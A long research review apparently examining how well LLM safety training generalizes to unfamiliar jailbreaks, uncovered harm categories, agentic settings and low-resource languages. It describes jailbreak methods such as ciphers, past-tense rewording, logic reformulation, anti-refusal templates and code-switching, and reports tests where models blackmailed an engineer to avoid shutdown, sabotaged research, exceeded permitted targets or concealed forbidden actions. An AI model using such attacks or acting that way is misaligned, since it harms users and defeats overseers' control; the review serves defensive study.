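Developers can often make a model resist a known attack by adding examples of it to the training data, but attacks left out of that data are a harder test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included past-tense examples and found that it could learn to resist past-tense attacks.

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran that test on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to give short refusals to plain harmful requests, using either 800 or 5,000 examples mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Training on 800 examples was enough to make the model reliably refuse new plain requests. As mismatched generalization predicts, its refusals generalized poorly to four kinds of attack that the training had not covered: jailbreaks collected from users, a cipher, rewording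 in the past tense, and persuasion. More examples of the same kind helped, especially against the last two.

Wang, Qin and colleagues then sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and counted the attack as a failure if even one answer was safe. On this measure, attack success rates fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model had the knowledge it needed to refuse but didn't use it consistently. However, the measure is very generous, so the result is better evidence that the model can refuse than that it is close to doing so. A model that refuses only 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of producing at least one refusal in 128 answers, and a user normally sees just one answer.

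Training the model on written reasoning about each request, as well as on the final refusal, substantially improved its resistance to the unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI had already applied a similar idea on a much larger scale.

#### Reasoning over a written policy

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, written rules help produce the training labels, but the model learns only from the labels and has to infer the rules. OpenAI argues that this wastes data and leaves the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests in the wrong places. A model that must answer at once also has no time to work out what a disguised request means. Deliberative alignment addresses both problems by teaching the model the policy's text and having it reason about that text before answering.

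OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. For each training request, it puts the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt and has a model write its reasoning and an answer. A reward model given the policy filters the results. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples with the policy removed from the prompts, so the model has to learn to recall the rules by itself. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to answers in line with the policy. People write the policy but don't have to write or label individual answers.

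OpenAI's published example shows how reasoning before answering can defeat an encoded jailbreak. A user sends a request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request and identifies both the user's aim of evading the police and the attempt to get round the policy. It then refuses. The reasoning step does much the same job as rewriting the input in plain English, but inside the chat model.

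According to OpenAI, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also did well on harmless requests that look unsafe. It reached the top of the scale on many of the company's hardest safety tests, and the training generalized strongly to situations unlike those in the training data. This is the best reason to expect training to do more than patch each new trick, because one general skill, working out what the user wants and comparing it with the rules, can work against many ways of disguising a request.

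It is less certain how well deliberative alignment works against new attacks, some of which AI agents now find themselves. OpenAI's system card for o1 credits the method with leading results on certain benchmarks, including resistance to "known jailbreaks". AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed those jailbreaks against models that did not reason about a policy, and he expected new ones to target the reasoning itself.

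The method may also work less well when other groups use it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on reasoning from larger open-weight models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, and using a larger teacher model did not always make them safer. When the researchers sampled eight answers per request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had first drawn a harmful answer. The harmful answers also stayed closer to what the model would have written before this training. These results fit the theoretical point that training makes harmful answers less likely but does not rule them out.

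Pathmanathan and Huang used that closeness to choose the safest of eight answers. This reduced the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced performance in mathematics and general knowledge. Since the students had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the findings are better evidence of the risks of copying the method with small models than of how OpenAI's own models behave.

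#### Training on trick questions

If jailbreaks work by hiding the real request, a model might learn to look past appearances from material that has nothing to do with safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tested this with 72,000 examples of what they call "cunning data", based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum known for absurd trick questions. One question is whether a person whose wallet has become lighter is now healthier. To answer such questions well, the model has to notice a false premise, a hidden goal or a play on words.

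They trained three small open-weight reasoning models by self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees a note that explains the trap. The model in training sees only the question and writes its own answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Some models then also received ordinary safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks among them. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the success rates were:

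| Model | As released | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

For all three models, trick questions alone helped more on this benchmark than safety training alone. Adding them before safety training lowered the success rate for every model on each of three benchmarks, by an average of 12 percentage points compared with safety training alone. Over-refusal rose slightly, by 0.8 to 2 points. Without safety training, the trick questions reduced over-refusal, but two of the models became noticeably worse at one programming test.

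The models' written reasoning gives a clue to the cause. Wang, Xu and colleagues had a judge model read it without being told which version had produced it. After safety training, models with and without the trick questions were about equally good at identifying the real purpose of a disguised request. But in models trained on trick questions, a safety rule stopped the harmful request before any planning began about 14 to 16 percentage points more often. Recognizing a harmful request and acting on that recognition seem to be partly separate skills, and the trick questions mostly improved the second.

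The evidence is limited. Each training setup ran only once, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the trick questions from that of self-distillation, because no model went through the same procedure with ordinary questions. About 1% of the examples concerned safety, and the researchers didn't test the training without them. The benefit also shrinks when the safety training is better. SInternal, an existing method that teaches a model to check answers for safety and then applies reinforcement learning, cut Qwen3-8B's WildJailbreak rate from 77% to 1.45% by itself. Training on trick questions before SInternal raised that figure to 4.05%, although across all nine combinations it lowered the average from 17.4% to 15.1%. The much larger drop from SInternal shows that ordinary refusal training can leave a lot of room for improvement.

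### Whether the answers are any use

A jailbreak gains little if the answer it produces is wrong, vague or beside the point. This applies most to unusual encodings, because a model that can barely read a request can't answer it well. Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood 44.8% of Welsh and Tamil instructions given as text, but only 2.8% of those given as pictures. Picture attacks also succeeded less often in those languages than in English (8.6% compared with 22.4%). In such cases the model's poor reading protects users more than its safety training does, and that protection will weaken as models get better at reading.

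Persuasion leaves the request in ordinary language, so the model has no such difficulty. Meincke and colleagues also used a stricter scale than a simple count of refusals. An answer that named chemicals but withheld quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, while full compliance required a substantive procedure with such details. Their judge model agreed fairly well with two human raters (a correlation of about 0.73). But the scale measures how specific an answer is, so a detailed procedure that fails in the laboratory would still count as full compliance.

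Rewording a request in the past tense falls somewhere between the two. The model can parse the question easily, but a reasonable answer to a question about history may be too general to use as instructions.

How much lost quality matters also depends on the type of harm. An error in one step can ruin a chemical synthesis, while a threatening message or a scam email can cause harm even if it is inaccurate.

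## Experiments with kinds of harm the training did not cover

Some experiments test kinds of harm that are new to the model's safety training, rather than new wordings of requests for familiar harms. Training can fail to cover a harm well in three ways. The harm may be missing from the developer's list of risk categories. It may be on the list, but the training data may contain few examples of it, or only one sort, such as short conversations. Or it may depend on an ability that the model lacked when the developer collected the examples. For instance, a model that can send email can carry out a fraud that earlier models could only describe. Developers can fix thin training with more or better examples, but someone has to notice a missing harm before they can train against it.

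### What a list of harms leaves out

Published lists of harm categories vary widely in length. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12, including violent crimes, defamation, and suicide and self-harm. SORRY-Bench, an academic test of refusal, has 44. AIR-Bench 2024 has 314, drawn from government regulations and company policies.

Training sets can use much broader categories. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes a training set that follows the taxonomies of SORRY-Bench and Meta's Llama 3 but sorts its examples into only seven groups: violent crimes, hate and discrimination, privacy, fake news, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and guns and illegal weapons. No group is specifically for fraud or hacking, so readers can't tell from the number of examples in each group whether the model learned to refuse requests for either.

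The list also affects the judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes two judge models. Meta fine-tuned one, a version of Llama Guard, to classify content under the MLCommons hazards. The other comes from SORRY-Bench and was fine-tuned on 2,640 pairs of unsafe requests and answers, which people had labelled by whether the model did what the user asked. A judge trained to detect particular hazards may pass a harmful answer that fits none of its categories. The SORRY-Bench judge should still detect that the model complied, but only if the test includes the question.

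Mental illness is an example of a gap that a more detailed list of harms reveals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on 13 categories, four of which concern users in distress. Each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy.

| Category | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
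| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The last two categories were new, and OpenAI tested the August model on them only in retrospect. If self-harm had been the only heading, the model would have scored 84%, the average of the first two rows. If all four categories had shared one heading, with equal numbers of questions, it would have scored 61%. That would have indicated a problem, but not that the model scored 27% in one of the new categories.

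A longer list of harm categories can leave few prompts for each one. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. A model that gives harmful answers to 15% of requests in a category still has about a 5% chance of passing 18 independent tests, so a perfect score there can't rule out a serious weakness.

Anthropic has tried to automate the search for gaps with a method called abstractive red-teaming. It looks for plain-language descriptions of large groups of user queries on which a model often violates a principle its developer expects it to follow. Fixed test sets miss rare failures, and machine-optimized attacks are so specific that real users are unlikely to type them. The developer could add a category found this way directly to its list. The method checks answers against a principle, so it will probably miss harms that no principle covers.

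### Emotional reliance and mental-health crises

OpenAI added its two new categories after problems arose in use. From early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond with empathy. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more eager to please, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and over-reliance. Many people were by then asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

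In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Helping people when they need it most*. Its first safeguards had prioritized acute self-harm. As an example of what they missed, OpenAI describes a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. A model that has learned to recognize forbidden requests would not refuse here, because the user has not made one.

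The same account describes a harm that the training had always covered, but not thoroughly. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI found the safeguards more reliable in short exchanges and wrote that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

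OpenAI then worked with more than 170 clinicians and wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train and test the model. It released the updated model on 3 October and later that month announced, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. The company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

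How much the update helped depends on the measure. On OpenAI's mental-health test, failures fell from 72.7% of answers to 7.4%, a drop of 90%. In real traffic the estimated drop was 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired answers in difficult mental-health conversations. That comparison should overstate the update's effect, because OpenAI had already reported in August that GPT-5 handled such emergencies better than GPT-4o. The clinicians' judgement is also uncertain, since they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Their result is still probably a better guide than the 90%, because the August model was likely to score low on a test built from existing models' failures, and OpenAI trained the October model towards the same definitions the test uses.

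By September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users and separate tests for users under 18. In other work, on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI again started with self-harm and harm to others.

### Refusal when the model can act

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether agents refuse malicious tasks. Its 110 tasks fall into 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and each requires several simulated tools. Without any jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the tasks and GPT-4o about half, while Mistral Large 2 refused almost none. A simple jailbreak template made refusals much rarer, and the models were still able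 to carry out many of the tasks.

Those models are old, and developers have since trained against malicious tasks like these, as Claude Sonnet 5's improved refusal of hacking requests suggests. AgentHarm also can't show that the tools caused the models to comply, because its tasks differ from the requests in ordinary chat tests.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models on harmful questions about pictures and on harmful grounding requests, which ask a model to mark the part of a picture that fits a description, such as the person who looks like a thief. On a benchmark of social bias, Qwen3-VL refused only about 10% of grounding requests and VisionReasoner almost none. After fine-tuning on such requests, both models refused most of them in all nine bias categories, usually more than 90%. On a broader benchmark with 15 categories of harm, the lowest refusal rates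 after fine-tuning were about 86%. The models could evidently learn to refuse grounding requests, but they needed examples. The remaining failures were mostly on requests to harm robots or property.

An agent can also cause harm when nobody asks it to. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model was an office assistant that learned it would soon be shut down and found evidence of an engineer's affair. Some models resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this and considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had produced it as a side effect, or the safety training had not covered the situation.

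Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which had been sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did changing what the model had learned about AI from documents before fine-tuning. Later reinforcement learning reduced it further, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning had been the cause. They think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on expectations it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, although it also misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude.

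They then changed some of the training conversations, in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak. They added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts more varied and complex, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were of no use for the request. Even so, mixing in these conversations produced a small but significant improvement on the tests with fictional dilemmas. Safety training can apparently become tied to incidental features of its examples, such as the absence of tools.

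Developers have added agent tests after incidents, as OpenAI did with mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the agent goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but a test built for that failure can't show how the model behaves in other kinds of situations.

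### Training on some cases and testing on others

The most direct way to find out whether safety training carries over to new kinds of harm would be to leave one kind out of the training and test the model on it. A company has little reason to leave a known harm out of a product's training, but it can train on one kind of situation and test on another.

Kutasov and colleagues did this with the fictional dilemmas. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists temptation. In a second version, the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons. To produce those replies, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about values such as openness and respect for rules, then removed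 the instructions before training. In a third set of examples, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but has no tools and faces no temptation itself.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
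| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, a model reread each conversation with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the reply to better fit the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

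A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on cases like those in a test, because the model can then pass the test while most of the problem remains. They make an exception for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one jailbreak.

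Models can also learn reasons from documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on artificial documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were about the test scenarios. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications of good behaviour. What a model learns from example refusals may also depend on such documents, which is a further reason to teach the rules themselves, as deliberative alignment does.

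Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, held out a test instead of a type of situation. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent tried to improve a model's scores on public benchmarks with training runs of about 30 minutes. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The results are encouraging for harms that a developer has listed but covered thinly. They offer less help with harms the developer has not listed, because without a benchmark the agents would have no score to improve.

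Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The document explains the research priorities of Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, so this assessment is an expert's judgement without measured rates like the 22% and 1% above. The team's reasons for its new priorities include real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people and computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

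The two accounts mostly agree. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over and some does not, which is compatible with Lindsey's "often". The most obvious kind, examples of good behaviour in cases like the test, carried over badly. But Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's remark suggests that these methods have not solved the problem in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that they ran most experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

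One possible reason for the difference is that the successful training was far from the main tests in format but much closer in subject. The training involved giving advice and the tests involved taking action, but both presented recognizable ethical dilemmas, where a model that has learned to reason about ethics has an obvious occasion to do so. An agent working on a hard technical task may exceed its permissions without meeting anything that looks like a moral choice. The results are also only indirect evidence about refusal, because they concern the model's own conduct, and a model that won't blackmail an engineer might still help a user do it.

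## Experiments that ask the same thing in different languages

Translating a request changes its words but should preserve its meaning, so experiments with translated requests measure how well refusals carry over to new wording. They also test whether someone who writes in Swahili gets the same protection as someone who writes in English, which matters even if nobody is attacking the model.

Researchers typically translate a fixed set of harmful English requests into several languages and send every version to the same model. A judge labels each answer, either in its original language or after machine translation back into English, and the researchers compare attack success rates across languages. They usually group languages by how much training text exists. One common rule counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

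A model that handles a language poorly may refuse, comply or produce nonsense, and judges usually label nonsense as invalid. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are harmful, 40 are refusals and 50 are invalid. The attack success rate is 10% if only harmful answers count as successes and 60% if invalid answers count too. Studies differ in which convention they use, so their figures are often not comparable.

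### The first results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the requests in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. In English, fewer than 1% got a harmful answer from GPT-4. In a single low-resource language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, nearly half did. In every high- or medium-resource language, fewer than 15% did.

The study's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as successful if it works in any of several low-resource languages. Two languages that each worked on a random half of the requests would together reach 75%. The fairer comparison is between nearly half and 15%, which is still a large gap. Resource level didn't explain everything, because many requests for child sexual abuse material also succeeded in Thai, a medium-resource language. On every other topic, requests succeeded much more often in low-resource languages.

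In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues used human translators to build MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in two situations. In one, a user asks in their own language and may get an unsafe answer without trying to defeat any safeguard. In the other, an attacker adds a known jailbreak to the request. According to a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

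The results of both studies fit mismatched generalization. GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu in pretraining to answer many requests, but its refusals had not carried over to Zulu. Its grasp of the language was still limited, and Yong and colleagues found that it often just named the language of a request or translated the request into English.

### Plain requests and deliberate attacks

Two years later, plain translation barely worked on some commercial models. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. On plain AdvBench requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time in every language, and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 1.6%. These rates are far below the nearly half found in the earlier test, though that test used Zulu and Scots Gaelic, while the low-resource languages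 in this one were Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Small open-weight models still had a wide gap between languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests in English and 52% in Bengali.

Atil and colleagues also tried two jailbreaks. One restates the request in formal logic. The other is a template that combines rules against refusing with text optimized to make GPT-4o comply. The table gives average rates of harmful answers to 200 requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. "High" is the average for English, Spanish, German and Chinese, and "low" is the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

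| Model | Plain, high | Plain, low | Logic, high | Logic, low | Template, high | Template, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 6% | 56% | 60% | 21% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 3% | 8% | 15% | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 40% | 60% | 43% | 43% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 50% | 65% | 38% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 30% | 54% | 39% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 36% | 70% | 27% | 95% | 72% |

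Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Across all six models, English ranked as the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under the logic attack. The table supports their conclusion only for some models. The three smallest models did worse in high-resource languages under both attacks, and Llama 3.1 70B did so only under the logic attack. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in low-resource languages under both. Lemofouet and colleagues describe the same study as finding low-resource languages more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which is true of the two commercial models but not of the three smallest.

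Atil and colleagues suggest that this happens because models understand high-resource languages better and so can follow a strange request in them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was similarly protected from encoded requests because it could not read them. The way Atil and colleagues score answers strengthens the effect, because they don't count invalid answers as harmful. A small model that responds to a logical formula in Telugu with nonsense therefore looks safe.

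Averages also hide large differences between individual languages. Under the template attack, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no harmful answers in English but gave them 45% of the time in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 13% in Bengali. GPT-4o's rate was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. In one example of this attack, Sonnet 4 gave instructions in Turkish for disabling the tracker on a rental scooter but declined to give them in English, partly because they might enable theft.

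A language can therefore have plenty of training text and still be poorly protected. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found further evidence of this in 38,400 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max. Jailbreaks in Chinese consistently succeeded more often than the same jailbreaks in English, although Chinese is a high-resource language and Chinese companies built two of the four models. The study used only 32 different questions, but human reviewers checked the answers.

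### Messages that mix languages

Code-switching means using two or more languages in one message. Song and colleagues (2025), as reported by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that mixed-language requests got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 40% of the time. The success rate depended on how different the languages were and how the researchers arranged them.

Those requests were unlike normal bilingual speech because, as Marx and Dunaiski (2026) describe in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Song and colleagues translated pieces of each request into randomly chosen languages and put them back together. The figures measure an artificial attack on two old models and don't show how often a Nigerian who moves between Hausa and English in one sentence gets an unsafe answer. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that code-switching is normal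 in many African communities, so a weakness there could affect people who don't realize they are doing anything unusual. Testing for it would require real messages from bilingual people.

### Conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. People labelled all the answers. When given single translated requests from MultiJail, only DeepSeek-V3 answered harmfully more than 10% of the time, with 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. The test had only 47 requests, so 17% is about eight harmful answers, and it could easily have missed a moderate gap between languages.

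Longer conversations worked far better. Marx and Dunaiski translated 55 conversations in which human testers had led a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. They first sent the translated messages automatically. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies.

| Language | Automatic, seven models | Native speakers, three models |
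|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% |
| Zulu | 49% | 62% |
| Xhosa | 46% | 58% |

Here English was among the least safe languages, partly because the original conversations came from a collection of successful English jailbreaks, which favored attacks in English from the start. Poor translation was another reason. Answers in Zulu and Xhosa were more often irrelevant or meaningless, and success rates rose with translation quality. Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality "the critical factor" and cite the improvement when native speakers took over.

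That improvement is weaker evidence than it seems. Success in English rose by 15 percentage points, more than in Zulu or Xhosa, even though English needed no translation. In any language, a person who can respond to a refusal is probably more effective than a fixed script. The native speakers also tested only three of the seven models, so part of the change may be due to the choice of models.

Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, yet attack success rates in Afrikaans were much closer to those in English. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch, so a model can probably use what it has learned from Dutch text. The attacker's skill mattered more than the language. Success rates among the three Zulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, a wider gap than the one between Zulu and English.

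### Agreement with harmful opinions

A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user who expresses a dangerous or false opinion, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o too agreeable. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in 38 languages. They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 33 topics, from technology to illegal activities, making about 1.1 million comparisons in total.

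Because weak models often write nonsense in rare languages, Shah and colleagues didn't ask for answers. They gave each model a statement and two prepared replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. For a reply of N tokens, y₁ to y_N, to a prompt x, they calculated

score = (log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N−1)) / N.

The model counted as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. Dividing by N keeps a long reply from scoring lower merely because of its length.

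All six models preferred agreement more often in the five languages that Shah and colleagues call zero-shot than in high-resource languages. These five, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from fine-tuning data. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model made for Indian languages. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 12B had almost no gap between high-resource languages and the next group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those languages. If this explanation is right, developers can close the gap for the languages they target, but speakers of other languages don't automatically benefit.

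Dangerous topics got no extra protection. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use. On the latter, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in zero-shot languages.

The method measures which of two texts a model prefers, so a model that understands neither still gets a score. Its choices might be close to random, so an increase from 20% to 50% could mean that the model doesn't understand the texts. Rates above 70% are too high for random choice, but they could arise if the agreeing replies use more common words. Two volunteers per language checked the translations and agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Gross translation errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but one reply may still sound more natural than the other.

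Shah and colleagues also found that sycophancy was higher where a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, needed more tokens per word. They suggest that safety training works less well on words split into many tokens. However, they counted words by the spaces between them, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese normally have no spaces between words. In these languages, which had the worst results, a whole phrase therefore counts as one long word. The measure may partly reflect differences between writing systems, and a correlation cannot show that splitting words into more tokens causes sycophancy.

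### Reusing the model's English safeguards

Good example answers in Javanese or Swahili are expensive and hard to produce, which makes it difficult to fix the problem by adding safety training in more languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models to apply the refusals they had learned in English to requests in other languages. Their method needs translated requests but no example answers.

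As in the training on trick questions, the model in training (the student) learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself (the teacher). The student receives a harmful request in only one language, such as Bengali, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. After training, the student should respond to the Bengali request alone the way the teacher responds when it also has the English version.

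Some tokens matter more than others, since the start of a refusal largely determines the rest of the answer. The method therefore gives each token a weight,

w = (1 − H / log 32) × (1 − p),

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's choice among its 32 most likely next tokens, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's favourite. The weight is high when the teacher is sure and the student disagrees. If the first factor is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's favourite a 10% chance, the weight is 0.81. For a filler word with a first factor of 0.6 and a student probability of 80%, it is 0.12. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over each answer.

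Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail in ten languages. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on safe answers that GPT-4o had written in the four training languages. The table gives the attack success rates, which count both harmful and invalid answers as failures.

| Language | Qwen3-8B, original | Fine-tuned | Self-distilled | Llama 3 8B, original | Fine-tuned | Self-distilled |
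|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% | 3.8% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 16.8% | 39.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Average of all ten | 21.7% | 17.1% | 10.0% | 21.2% | 8.5% | 2.0% |

Much of the 95% in the Swahili row may be nonsense, so the row isn't clear evidence that Qwen3-8B helps with 95% of harmful requests or that ordinary safety training makes no difference. After self-distillation, only 6.7% of the Swahili answers were harmful and 61% were invalid. Qin and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the original model, but they do give an example. When asked how much to charge men for sex with the user's 18-year-old daughter, the original model reasoned as if the question were about a wedding gift, then answered by repeating the same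 few Swahili words over and over. A model in this state gives Swahili speakers little usable harmful advice, though it can't serve them well.

The choice of convention probably also explains much of a disagreement about an older model, Qwen2.5 7B. On plain Swahili requests, Qin and colleagues report a failure rate of 99%, while Atil and colleagues report harmful answers to 17% of HarmBench requests and 36% of AdvBench requests.

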